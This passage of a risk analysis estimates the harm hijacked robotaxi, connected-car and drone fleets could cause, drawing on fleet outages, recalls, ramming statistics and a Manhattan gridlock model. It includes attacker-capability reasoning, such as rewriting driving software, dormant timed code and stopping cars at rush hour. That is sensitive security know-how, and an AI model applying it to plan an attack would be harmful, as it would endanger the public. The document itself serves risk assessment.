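Much of this reassurance concerns steering and braking, but an intruder may be able to send cars somewhere without controlling either. The California DMV rules exclude choosing destinations from their definition of the driving task, and they let remote assistants give a car revised goals. They also include a sensible requirement that companies direct their fleets out of an area when emergency officials ask, which means a fleet needs a way to redirect many cars at once.

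The UN's vehicle forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, the text refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination (ending automated driving from afar). A British proposal summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026) warns that a car could be susceptible to unauthorized requests from an operator under cyberattack. UN cybersecurity rules already require carmakers to manage risks from their suppliers, but a company that runs a taxi service with another company's cars is a customer rather than a supplier.

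### One intruder, three kinds of car

Suppose an intruder controls a carmaker's servers and can install altered software on a car's main computer, but cannot change the separate units that run the steering, brakes and motor. The table shows what the intruder could probably do.

| Intruder's aim | Ordinary connected car | Car with hands-off driver assistance | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop it | Often, for example by disrupting engine power | Yes | Yes, since it already accepts orders to stop |
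| Make it accelerate | Perhaps, through cruise control, but the driver can brake | Yes, within the system's limits, but the driver can brake | Yes, unless an independent controller intervenes |
| Steer it | At most a nudge, which the driver can overpower | Yes, but an attentive driver can take over | Yes, unless an independent controller intervenes |
| Guide it to a chosen place with nobody aboard | No, because it can't drive itself | Perhaps, in some models | Yes, since this is its normal job |

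If the intruder could also rewrite the separate units, the ordinary car would become much more dangerous to its driver and nearby traffic, but it still couldn't seek out pedestrians.

For robotaxis, the kind of access an intruder has makes the biggest difference. An intruder who could only send normal commands could direct a thousand cars to one hospital and block its entrances, but the cars would still try to avoid people, so *f*, the share of commanded machines that can be forced into hitting people, would be close to zero. If the intruder could alter the driving software and the cars had no truly independent safety controller, *f* could be close to one.

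Cars with hands-off assistance are harder to judge, and there are far more of them. A driver on board can intervene, but most cars are parked and empty for most of the day. In June 2025, Tesla had a new Model Y drive itself from its Texas factory to the buyer's home with nobody inside. Tesla's early robotaxis were also Model Ys, very similar to the ones it sells to the public. New software alone might therefore be enough to let at least some customers' cars drive empty. But older Teslas have weaker computers, and many other makers' systems work only on mapped highways. If a tenth of several million Teslas could drive themselves through a city after an update, they would outnumber the world's robotaxis by more than ten to one.

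## Reading the record of robotaxis that failed together

No hijacking of a robotaxi fleet is on public record, so accidental failures are the nearest thing to a test. Several times since 2022, dozens of robotaxis have stopped together. Smaller groups have made the same mistake one after another. In each case the cars shared something that went wrong, such as a server, a team of remote assistants or a piece of software.

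### Cars that lost contact

On the evening of May 18, 2022, Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost touch with its entire fleet for 20 minutes. WIRED's *Cruise's Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (2022), drawing on internal documents, reported that the cars sat in the street and that staff lost the tools they needed to clear them. They could not see where the cars were, talk to passengers or use the system for steering stopped cars to the roadside. Cruise replied that the cars had been able to move over using their own fallback systems.

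Six weeks later, on June 28, nearly 60 Cruise cars stopped working over a 90-minute period after losing contact with a company server. An eyewitness quoted in the San Francisco Examiner's *Cruise driverless cars blocked traffic for hours Tuesday night* (2022) said that as many as 20 of them stood at one intersection for about two hours. One driver, boxed in along with a bus for disabled passengers, escaped by driving over the median.

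These outages seem to have caused inconvenience rather than injuries. No detailed account of the server fault or any repair appears to be public. Whatever Cruise changed did not end the problem. On August 11, 2023, as many as ten of its cars stopped in the city's North Beach district. The company blamed wireless connectivity, according to Autobody News' *Cruise Explains Driverless Robotaxi Traffic Fiasco in San Francisco*.

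The largest stoppage of this kind happened in the Chinese city of Wuhan on March 31, 2026. Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) says police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service were blocking roads. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reported that a traffic officer put the number at 100 or more and that police blamed a "system failure". Caixin's summary puts the Wuhan fleet at over 1,000 cars in late 2024. If the fleet was still that size, either the fault didn't affect most of the cars, most were parked, or people reported only the ones in their way.

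Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, describes a passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped on an elevated section of a ring road. His 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. His calls to customer service went unanswered, and an automated voice in the car mentioned a "network issue" only after about half an hour. The doors opened, but Lu stayed inside because of the traffic rushing past. Police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

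Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the cars had probably lost their connection to Baidu's servers and that the driving software itself had not failed. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site iFeng, gives the same cause and reports that the lost connection triggered the cars' procedure for reaching a minimal-risk condition, the safe state, usually a stop, that a driverless vehicle should reach when it cannot continue. By early September, Baidu had still not published the cause or described its repairs.

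A car stopped in a live lane of an elevated road is hardly safe. Zhu said the cars should have pulled over. Smith has pushed for years to add a minimum standard to the engineering definition of a minimal-risk condition. He argues that a system that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, perhaps should not count as fully driverless.

Baidu's Apollo Go suspended its whole Wuhan service on April 1. A few weeks later, the Chinese government stopped issuing new permits for autonomous driving nationwide, so companies could not add cars, begin new tests or enter new cities (Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). The freeze also held back Baidu's competitors, whose cars had not stopped in Wuhan. It lasted until July, according to San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*. The self-driving company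 Momenta then got a license to test in Shenzhen (Tessier (2026), in *Robotaxis en Chine*). In early August, Apollo Go returned to a few outlying districts of Wuhan.

A draft mandatory national standard, finished in June, addresses the fault more directly. It requires a car's onboard system to handle an unstable connection or the failure of remote assistance. A car that met the standard should be able to leave the ring road before stopping.

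### The San Francisco blackout

In Waymo's largest failure, the cars' shared weak point was the team of remote assistants who help them. On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and they wait for the answer. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

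Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities commission a timeline. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. For the first five hours they had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, answers slowed and some cars waited at intersections. Waymo suspended service at 5:55 p.m. and told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves.

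A backlog like this can form abruptly, even if nothing in the cars has changed. If assistants can answer 100 requests a minute and 120 arrive, 200 cars are waiting after ten minutes, and the next car to request help will wait two minutes. After half an hour, the wait is six minutes.

Even so, Waymo's figures don't fully explain the jam. If all 7,000 crossings had happened in the six hours before the suspension, they would have averaged about 20 a minute. Even if each request took half a minute, the roughly 70 assistants Waymo reported having on duty in February 2026 could answer 140 a minute. They also had to help the rest of the fleet, and the requests may have come in a short burst. But Smith's suggestion that the industry manages its queues badly looks plausible here, as does several experts' suspicion that the cars also had trouble with their mobile connection. Smith also noticed that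 some stranded robotaxis were blocking others, which would have made the jam harder to clear.

The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, roughly two per car. The car drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops, and somebody had to fetch it after the others, which numbered at most 63. Some of the stops had ordinary causes such as congestion.

San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, heard that Waymos were blocking emergency vehicles and phoned the company's chief executive to get them off the road (Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025)). Waymo later conceded that this had happened in a "small number of instances", and it knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved themselves (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026)). None of these accounts mentions an injury, but a crash report wouldn't record harm to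 a patient whose ambulance was delayed.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's remedies are consistent with that view. Staff now get an alert when requests about dark signals surge, and Waymo can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests for help.

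### The same mistake, car after car

Faults in the driving software have looked different. On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backward at an angle, so that part of the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo hit the pickup from behind. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speeds and injured nobody. Waymo concluded that its software could mispredict the path of a vehicle towed at such an angle, and by January 12, 2024, it had updated all 444 cars that had the fault (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024)). It filed the recall the following month.

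The school-bus fault of 2025 came from two pieces of software that worked badly together. Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. An August 20 release changed how the cars predicted what other road users meant to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 cars and lists 12 traffic citations but no collisions.

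The timing shows how a fault can go undetected through a gradual release even when no one is hiding it. Waymo deployed the new software broadly in mid-September, almost four weeks after the release date. The first incident it later traced to the fault happened on September 22, when most of the fleet already had the software.

One car's failure in April 2026 led to a recall of Waymo's whole fleet. The empty car detected floodwater on a San Antonio road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove into it (The Next Web (2026)). Nobody was hurt. Waymo temporarily suspended its service in the city (TTNews (2026)). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 cars, and Waymo was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the report in May.

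Waymo's temporary fix for the flooding, which changed maps and limited driving in bad weather, reached every affected car on the day of the incident. The company's software fixes for problems involving buses and towed vehicles took 12 and 23 days to spread. Map changes can therefore reach Waymo's whole fleet within a day, which would leave little time to notice a malicious one.

#### From construction zones to a freeway ban

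The same month, on April 11 and 19, Waymo's cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway work zones six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it improved the cars' ability to recognize closures. Then, on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had failed to recognize the construction zone, or had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. Nobody was injured and the cars hit nothing (TTNews' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*). Waymo took its cars off freeways again, recalled 3,871 of them and had updated every driverless car by June 29.

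The update did not solve the problem. On November 5, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day in San Francisco, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic (ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026)). Again there were no collisions or injuries in the construction zone. On November 11, the California DMV barred Waymo from carrying passengers or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. It said the incidents had followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions" (KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026)).

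Waymo has paused freeway rides elsewhere, but that pause does not cover tests with trained staff behind the wheel. The California ban has no end date, and Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it is lifted (MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026)). The same cars still drive on city streets with the same software, so the ban limits where a fault can do harm without reducing the number of cars that have it.

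| Failure | Cars | What the cars shared | Duration | Reported injuries | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, May 18, 2022 | Whole fleet | Contact with the company | 20 minutes | None | Not published |
| Cruise, June 28, 2022 | Nearly 60 | A server | 90 minutes or more | None | Not published |
| Waymo and the towed pickup, December 2023 | 2 | Driving software | Several minutes | None | New software within about a month |
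| Waymo and school buses, fall 2025 | 12 citations | One software release | About eight weeks | None | New software by November 17 |
| Waymo in the blackout, December 2025 | 829 in the area | Remote assistants | About an hour before suspension | None | Alerts and blackout warnings |
| Apollo Go in Wuhan, March 2026 | At least 100 | Probably a server link | Up to two hours | None | Not published |
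| Waymo and the flood, April 2026 | 1 | Driving software | One incident | None | Driving limits the same day |
| Waymo in construction zones, spring 2026 | 7 in the Bay Area, after 6 incidents in Phoenix | Driving software | April 11 to May 18 | None | New software by June 29, which proved inadequate |
| Waymo on freeways, November 5 and 6, 2026 | 3 in one closure, 1 at a police roadblock | Driving software | Two days | None | Off freeways for now |

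### Do cars with the same software err alike?

Robotaxis do fail together, but the most striking cases are not the best evidence. In Phoenix, two Waymos hit the same pickup while it was being towed at an odd angle. If an ordinary driver would hit it once in a thousand encounters, two unrelated drivers in a row would both hit it once in a million. Two copies of the same program facing nearly the same scene should do nearly the same thing, so the second collision is much less surprising if shared software caused it. But this calculation proves little, because nobody has reported how many other Waymos passed the pickup safely.

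The three cars in one closure are similarly hard to interpret. Human drivers also follow one another past badly placed cones, so conditions at a site may partly explain a cluster of errors there.

The school-bus case is stronger because Waymo traced the behavior to one software release and had not seen it in earlier ones. This is close to a before-and-after experiment on 3,000 cars. The diagnosis is Waymo's own, but the company had little reason to invent a fault in its software.

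All 3,067 cars had that fault, but they didn't all drive past school buses at once. A car had to meet a stopped bus and misjudge it in a particular way, so the errors came one at a time over several weeks. A lost connection or overloaded staff caused the events that stopped dozens of cars within an hour or two. Shared software gives cars the same fault, but for them to fail together, something else has to trigger it in all of them at once.

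An attacker could supply the trigger, for example by planting code that stays dormant until a set date. A hijacked fleet could therefore probably act together more closely than the robotaxis did in these accidents.

### Why so few people got hurt

The nine failures in the table are too few to show that even a badly broken fleet is fairly harmless. If each had carried a 28% chance of killing someone, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance of getting through all nine without a death (0.72^9 ≈ 0.05). Past failures are also a guide to the next one only if it resembles them.

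A deliberate attack might not resemble these failures at all. The cars in Wuhan stopped because engineers had designed them to stop when something went wrong. The cars that passed school buses had one bad rule, but Waymo wrote in its recall report that the sensors and software for avoiding people "remained fully functional". Accidents usually break one part of a system and leave the rest working, but an intruder who could rewrite the driving software could also disable the part that avoids people.

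How much we can learn from the record depends on the intruder's access. Someone who could only cut the connection, flood the assistants with requests or send cars to the wrong place would probably cause something like Wuhan or the blackout. Nine failures without a reported injury give some reassurance about that kind of attack, but they are almost no evidence of what would happen if someone rewrote a fleet's driving software to hit people.

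Even a response meant to be safe can injure someone. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The table omits this crash because it involved only one Cruise car, but the recall that followed covered 950 cars, because they all had the same software for responding to a collision. The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The DMV had already told Cruise to halve its fleet that August, after a crash with a fire truck injured a passenger (WPR's *Driverless car startup Cruise's no good, terrible year*).

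The rear-end crashes in Wuhan support the same conclusion. About a hundred robotaxis stopped on main roads at nine in the evening, and most drivers behind them braked in time. An intruder could stop the cars at a worse time, such as a foggy rush hour, and could kill people without changing the driving software.

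## Estimating deaths from hijacked cars

Drivers have deliberately hit people with cars hundreds of times, and those attacks are the closest guide to how many people a hijacked car could kill. The robotaxi failures were accidents, so they don't show how deadly a deliberate attack would be.

### Deaths in deliberate rammings

The Mineta Transportation Institute, a research center at San José State University, keeps a database of attacks in which drivers deliberately hit members of the public. *Update on Vehicle Rammings* (Jenkins and Butterworth, 2025) counts 270 attacks worldwide from 2013 to July 2025. These killed 480 people, an average of 1.8 per attack.

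One attack raises that average substantially. In July 2016, a man drove a large truck through a crowd in Nice, France, and killed 86 people, 18% of all the deaths in the data. Without that attack, the worldwide average falls to 1.5, and the French average falls from 7.3 to 0.2.

| Where | Attacks | Deaths | Deaths per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | 270 | 480 | 1.8 |
| Worldwide without Nice | 269 | 394 | 1.5 |
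| United States | 85 | 56 | 0.7 |
| Israel and the Palestinian Territories | 70 | 27 | 0.4 |
| China | 20 | 163 | 8.2 |
| United Kingdom | 14 | 17 | 1.2 |
| Germany | 12 | 32 | 2.7 |
| France | 12 | 88 | 7.3 |
| France without Nice | 11 | 2 | 0.2 |

Jenkins and Butterworth (2019) warn in *Smashing Into Crowds*, an earlier edition of the research, that reporting of minor incidents in China may be incomplete. This could partly explain the country's high average.

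The typical attack kills fewer people than the larger averages suggest. In the United States, 85 attacks killed 56 people, but two of those attacks killed 22 of them, 14 in New Orleans in 2025 and eight in New York in 2017. The other 83 attacks killed 34 people, so at least 49 attacks killed no one and the US median is zero. The median is also zero for Israel and the Palestinian Territories, where 70 attacks killed 27 people. The same calculation for the other countries shows that the worldwide median can't be higher than one.

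*Patterns in vehicle-ramming attacks*, a study of 36 attacks in the Israeli military's trauma registry from 2015 to 2019, gives a median of one death and three casualties per incident. The death figure is hard to reconcile with Mineta's total of 27 deaths over a much longer period. It may be the median only for attacks in which someone died.

Injury counts are less reliable than death counts. Jenkins and Butterworth report 450 or more wounded in Nice, but their total for all twelve French attacks is 250.

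#### The attacks of 2024 to 2026

Between November 2024 and July 2025, 27 attacks killed 76 people. The table includes the deadliest of these, three that injured many people without killing anyone, and two later cases.

| Place and date | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|
| Guangdong, China, November 2024 | Nearly 40 | Dozens |
| Magdeburg, Germany, December 2024 | 6 | Close to 300 |
| New Orleans, January 2025 | 14 | 57 |
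| Munich, February 2025 | 2 | 35 |
| Mannheim, Germany, March 2025 | 2 | 14 |
| Vancouver, April 2025 | 11 | 32 |
| Osaka, May 2025 | 0 | 7 |
| Liverpool, May 2025 | 0 | More than 50 |
| Los Angeles, July 2025 | 0 | At least 37 |
| Berlin, July 2026 | 1 | At least 17 |
| Northern France, August 2026 | 2 | 10 |

The six deadly attacks from the nine-month period account for nearly all 76 deaths. The other 21 attacks killed two or three people in total, so the median for that period was also zero.

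The Berlin figures come from The National's *One killed as van drives into crowd at Berlin festival* (2026), and that case may not have been deliberate. For the French attack, which was deliberate, ABC News' *Car rams pedestrians in northern France, killing 1 and injuring 10* (2026) first reported one death, and The Express Tribune's *2 killed, 10 injured when driver deliberately plows into pedestrians* (2026) later reported two. Early reports often understate deaths because some of the injured die later, as two people did after the Munich attack.

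### From a human driver to a hijacked car

In the formula for total deaths, *h* × *T* is the number of people each hijacked car kills. A ramming usually ends within minutes, when the car crashes or somebody stops it, so deaths per attack can be used as an estimate of *h* × *T* if each car makes only one attack.

The worldwide average of 1.8 is probably too high for this purpose, partly because attacks that kill few people often go unrecorded. Between 2018 and 2019, Jenkins and Butterworth expanded their database from 78 attacks to 184, mostly by searching harder for old ones. The average fell from 3.6 deaths to 2.6, because the 106 attacks they added had killed an average of about 1.9 people. Jenkins and Butterworth explain that a first search of news reports finds the attacks with many casualties, and only a more thorough one finds the rest. The attacks they still haven't found probably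 killed even fewer.

Their database also leaves out the rammings at US protests in the summer of 2020, which they consider a different phenomenon. They examined 52 of those incidents and judged 19 clearly malicious and 16 possibly so. Almost all the drivers seemed to want to frighten the marchers rather than kill them. The only death they attribute to these attacks was from a shooting. Adding the 19 clearly malicious cases, in which no one died from the collision, would lower the US average from 0.66 deaths per attack to 0.54.

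The human attackers also had advantages that a hijacked car might lack. Those who killed the most people had usually planned the attack and chosen a crowd, and they had often obtained a heavy truck. Attacks with rented vehicles, which were mostly planned, made up 5% of the cases in the 2019 data but 29% of the deaths. Without them, the average falls from 2.6 deaths per case to about 2. Most vehicles in a hijacked fleet would be ordinary passenger cars, and many would be parked, charging or on roads with no pedestrians when the hijacking began.

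Barriers that protect pedestrians from human attackers would also stop hijacked cars. In the Mineta Transportation Institute's *Rising Vehicle Ramming Threats Pose Ongoing Continuing Risk, New Report Warns* (2025), Jenkins suggests that stronger protection at public events is one likely reason deaths have not risen as fast as attacks.

Other differences could make a hijacked car deadlier than one driven by the average attacker. Many rammings are impulsive acts by people in a mental health crisis, who may give up or lose control of the car. More than a quarter of the attackers in the full database died, which presumably deters others and ends some attacks early. Someone controlling a car from far away doesn't risk dying in the attack, and police can't end it by arresting the driver. A hijacked car might also have passengers who could be killed.

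The number of cars also affects how many people each one kills. After a single ramming, a city's ambulances and hospitals can treat a few dozen people, which saves many of the injured. If there were a hundred rammings on the same afternoon, some of the injured would wait too long for treatment. But fewer people would probably be outside during the later attacks.

Half a death per car seems a reasonable starting estimate, matching the US average excluding New Orleans (42 deaths in 84 attacks). The true figure could easily be as low as 0.1 or as high as 2. If deaths grow in proportion to the number of cars, a thousand hijacked cars would kill about 500 people, with a plausible range of 100 to 2,000. There is no evidence for that assumption, since no one has carried out an attack with even ten cars at once.

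This estimate applies only to cars that someone can steer at people, mainly robotaxis with altered driving software.

### The 3,000-death estimate

An attack on conventional cars would have to kill mainly by making them crash. *Kill Switch*, a 2019 report by the American campaign group Consumer Watchdog, estimates that a "fleet-wide hack" at rush hour could kill about 3,000 people, roughly as many as the attacks of September 11, 2001. The group worked on the report for five months with car industry engineers, who remained anonymous to protect their jobs. Its main proposal was a 50-cent switch that would let drivers disconnect their cars from the internet.

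The calculation behind the 3,000 deaths covers much less than a whole fleet. Consumer Watchdog took one model year from one large carmaker, about three million cars in the United States, and made four assumptions:

- The attacker has infected 80% of the cars in advance.
- About 7% of them are on the road when the attack begins.
- The attack makes 80% of those cars crash.
- One person dies for every 200 crashes, as in ordinary US traffic.

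Together these give

3,000,000 × 0.8 × 0.07 × 0.8 ÷ 200 ≈ 670 deaths

or one death for roughly every 4,500 cars that the maker sold that year.

Consumer Watchdog then argued that a deliberate attack would be deadlier than ordinary accidents, partly because emergency services could not keep up. It thought the rate might rise "as high as" one death per 1,000 cars, which for three million cars gives the 3,000 deaths. This last step more than quadruples the estimate, and no calculation supports it. The group also treats an upper limit as a prediction when it says "we can still expect" that number of deaths.

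An upward adjustment is reasonable. A car whose driver has suddenly lost control of it could well crash harder than one in a typical accident, and 134,000 crashes at once would be too many for the country's ambulances. But rush-hour traffic is often slow, which would make many of the crashes less severe. It is also hard to know whether 80% of the affected drivers would crash, since drivers can often steer to the roadside or use a parking brake.

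The 80% infection rate is the least certain assumption. An intruder who controlled the maker's update system could reach most of the cars, but one who had to break into them individually probably couldn't. If the attacker infected 20% of the cars and 40% of those on the road crashed, the same formula would give 84 deaths. The estimate can therefore range from under a hundred to several thousand deaths without any absurd assumptions.

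#### Compared with an ordinary month

In most recent years, between 36,000 and 40,000 people have died on US roads, or a little over 3,000 a month. Consumer Watchdog's scenario would cause about a month's worth of road deaths in one evening. The 670 deaths that follow from its four assumptions equal about a week's worth.

This comparison helps show the scale but could make the attack seem more tolerable than it would be. Ordinary road deaths are spread across the country and over time, so each hospital receives only a few crash victims at a time. In this scenario, about a week's worth of crashes would happen almost at once. People would also have reason to fear a second attack from cars that were still connected.

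Consumer Watchdog points out that carmakers often keep the same basic design for four to six years, so one flaw could affect several model years and raise the death toll. At the group's lower rate, a hack of five years of cars from one maker would cause about 3,300 deaths. The headline figure could therefore be about right for a fleet-wide hack, though the group reached it differently.

#### Crashing cars or aiming them

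The two estimates differ greatly in how many people each car kills. In Consumer Watchdog's scenario, about 168,000 infected cars are on the road when the attack begins. That works out to 0.004 deaths per moving car if 670 people die, and 0.018 if 3,000 die. The estimate for a car that someone steers at people is half a death, more than 100 times the lower figure.

By these estimates, about 1,300 aimed cars would kill as many people as an attack on an entire model year of three million. Control over steering and navigation therefore matters more than the number of cars, unless the difference in numbers is very large. Connected cars far outnumber robotaxis, so a hack that only made cars crash could still kill more people than a hijacked robotaxi fleet if it reached enough of them.

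### When stopped cars block every lane

An intruder might only be able to make cars stop. Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019), in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, studied what would happen to a city if hackers disabled many cars at once and left them where they were. Other drivers would steer around the stopped cars until they reached a place where every lane was blocked.

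On a two-lane road, one stopped car leaves the other lane open, but two stopped cars, one in each lane, block the road if they are too close together for a third car to weave between them. The model allows 7 meters for each car, including the small gap that drivers leave in dense traffic, so the third car needs at least 14 meters between the centers of the stopped cars.

Suppose the two cars stop at random points along a road of length *L*. The chance that they are at least a distance *s* apart is (1 − *s*/*L*)^2. The chance that they are closer than that, and so block the road, is

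1 − (1 − *s*/*L*)^2 = (*s*/*L*) × (2 − *s*/*L*)

With more stopped cars, there are more pairs that could block the road. If each lane has *ρ* stopped cars per kilometer, it has *Lρ* in total, and a two-lane road has (*Lρ*)^2 pairs. For a road with *k* lanes, the probability *P* that stopped cars block every lane is

*P* = 1 − [1 − (*s*/*L*)^(*k*−1) × (2 − *s*/*L*)^(*k*−1)]^((*Lρ*)^*k*)

On a two-lane road 1 kilometer long, with *s* = 0.014 kilometers and six stopped cars in each lane, the chance that any given pair blocks the road is 0.014 × 1.986 ≈ 0.028. There are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs, so

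*P* = 1 − (1 − 0.028)^36 ≈ 0.64

A dozen stopped cars, six in each of two lanes, would thus have about a 64% chance of closing a kilometer of road, although they would be less than 5% of the cars there in bumper-to-bumper traffic. With three in each lane, the chance drops to about 22%, because half as many cars form a quarter as many pairs that could block both lanes. With six in each of three lanes, the chance is about 15%. On a single-lane road, one stopped car is enough.

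The formula treats each pair as independent, although the same car belongs to several pairs. Vivek and colleagues checked it against simulated traffic and against recorded positions of real cars on American roads, and it predicted the blockages very accurately in both. These checks support the geometry, but they don't test whether hacked cars would stop at random points in their lanes, and drivers who lose power often coast to the side. The model also assumes that nobody pushes a car out of the way or drives along the shoulder.

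#### Breaking up Manhattan

Vivek and colleagues then applied the formula to a map of Manhattan. They gave each street a chance of being blocked, based on its length and number of lanes, and checked which intersections were still connected by open streets.

With up to about 10 stopped cars per kilometer per lane, only small groups of streets were cut off from the rest. At about 13, the network broke into separate pieces of similar size, so drivers could no longer cross the city. Above about 20, almost every street was blocked. The threshold of 13 is about a tenth of the cars that would fit bumper to bumper on Manhattan's streets, or about 30% of the cars there in moderate traffic.

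The threshold is this high because most Manhattan blocks are much shorter than a kilometer, and drivers who find one closed can often take the next. At the threshold, the formula gives a two-lane block of 100 meters about a 40% chance of being blocked. A two-lane road a kilometer long would have 13 cars in each lane and would almost certainly be blocked.

Honda, Toyota, Ford and General Motors each accounted for about 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State. If hackers disabled all of one maker's cars at rush hour, the same model gave a more than 40% chance of citywide disruption. With two makers, the chance was over 95%. These figures assume that every car of the brand can be hacked, but many older cars have no modem.

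#### Robotaxis are too thinly spread

Robotaxis are far below this threshold. In September 2026, Waymo had about seven cars per square mile of its service area in Los Angeles, the densest of its large markets. If a square mile of the city has roughly 70 kilometers of traffic lanes, that is about 0.1 cars per kilometer of lane, less than a hundredth of the threshold for Manhattan.

Comparing total numbers of cars avoids having to guess the length of the lanes. In the model, Manhattan's street network stayed over 95% connected when fewer than about 2,500 cars were disabled. That is twice as many cars as Waymo had in the whole San Francisco area. It is also about 110 cars per square mile, roughly 15 times Waymo's density in Los Angeles. Even if Waymo reached its target of 20,000 cars and put them all in its current cities, its average density would be well below 110 per square mile.

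But a city can have serious traffic trouble long before its street network breaks up. In one simulation, 2,500 stopped cars happened to block over 70% of the roads in the neighborhood just south of Central Park. The formula also leaves out ordinary jams, which build up behind a few stopped cars even when one lane stays open. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars delayed traffic and some emergency vehicles without coming close to the threshold. The model places cars at random, so it can't predict the effect of a fleet that someone has gathered in one place.

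#### How many people would die in a blocked city?

The model predicts which roads stay open, so any deaths have to be estimated separately. Vivek and colleagues measured how many intersections still had a route to a hospital. Nearly all of them did when there were fewer than about 10 stopped cars per kilometer per lane. Access fell sharply once the road network broke up. At about 30 stopped cars per kilometer per lane, only intersections next to a hospital still had access to one, about 0.5% of the total. Access to fire stations fell in the same way.

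Cardiac arrests give a rough idea of how many patients might die if gridlock stopped ambulances in Manhattan. About one American in a thousand has a cardiac arrest outside a hospital each year, and about a tenth of them survive. Among Manhattan's 1.6 million residents, that is four or five arrests a day and one survivor every two days. If no ambulance could move for 24 hours, anyone who would otherwise have survived a cardiac arrest would probably die, as would some people with strokes, severe bleeding or trouble breathing. Commuters and visitors would raise the number of deaths, while ambulance crews on foot and patients who live near a hospital would lower it. A day of complete gridlock might therefore cause between a few deaths and several dozen.

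Fires are harder to include in the estimate. On most days, a delayed fire engine would cause few or no deaths, but a single large apartment fire that no engine could reach might kill more people than all the ambulance delays combined.

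## Assessing delivery, consumer and crop-spraying drones

Drones can fly over the barriers that protect crowds from cars, but nearly all weigh a few pounds at most and are usually switched off. Delivery drones take off on their own, fly over houses all day and can weigh more than 80 pounds, but there are far fewer of them. A hijacked drone fleet would therefore probably kill fewer people than a hijacked robotaxi fleet of the same size, although there is little evidence about the heaviest drones.

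### Weight, speed and energy

The heaviest civilian drones weigh several hundred times as much as the lightest. The weight of Amazon's MK30 delivery drone in this table comes from DroneDJ's *Amazon drone crash reignites safety, regulation questions*, and the other figures are approximate.

| Aircraft | Weight | Payload | Top speed | Flight time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera drone | 0.5 to 2 pounds | Its own camera | 35 to 45 mph | 30 to 45 minutes |
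| Wing delivery drone | 11 pounds | 2.5 pounds | 65 mph | Under 30 minutes |
| Zipline home-delivery drone | About 60 pounds | 8 pounds | 70 mph | Under 30 minutes |
| Amazon MK30 | Over 80 pounds | 5 pounds | About 70 mph | Under 30 minutes |
| Large spraying drone | Over 200 pounds loaded | Tens of pounds of liquid | 20 to 30 mph | About 10 minutes with a full tank |

The force of a drone's impact depends largely on its kinetic energy, ½ × mass × speed². A 2-pound camera drone at 40 mph has about 150 joules. Amazon's drone at 70 mph has about 18,000 joules, and a two-tonne robotaxi at 30 mph has about 180,000. A car can also hit several people and keep going, whereas a drone usually breaks on the first hard object it strikes.

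### What happens when a drone hits someone

These energies overstate the injuries from small drones, which are mostly plastic and absorb part of the impact by bending and breaking. Drones with several rotors also fall more slowly than a piece of metal of the same mass because they have more drag, according to the safety magazine ISHN. In 2017, ASSURE, a group of universities that studies drone safety for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), published a study of injuries from small drones. Mississippi State University, which leads the group, said the three main types are blunt force trauma, cuts and penetrating wounds.

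The drone maker DJI welcomed the results in a statement that DroneLife (2017) quotes. It said that a Phantom 3 drone falling on a person's head had at most a 0.03% chance of causing a head injury, compared with 99% for a block of steel or wood of the same weight. A Phantom 3 weighs less than 3 pounds, so the comparison can't be applied to a heavier delivery drone.

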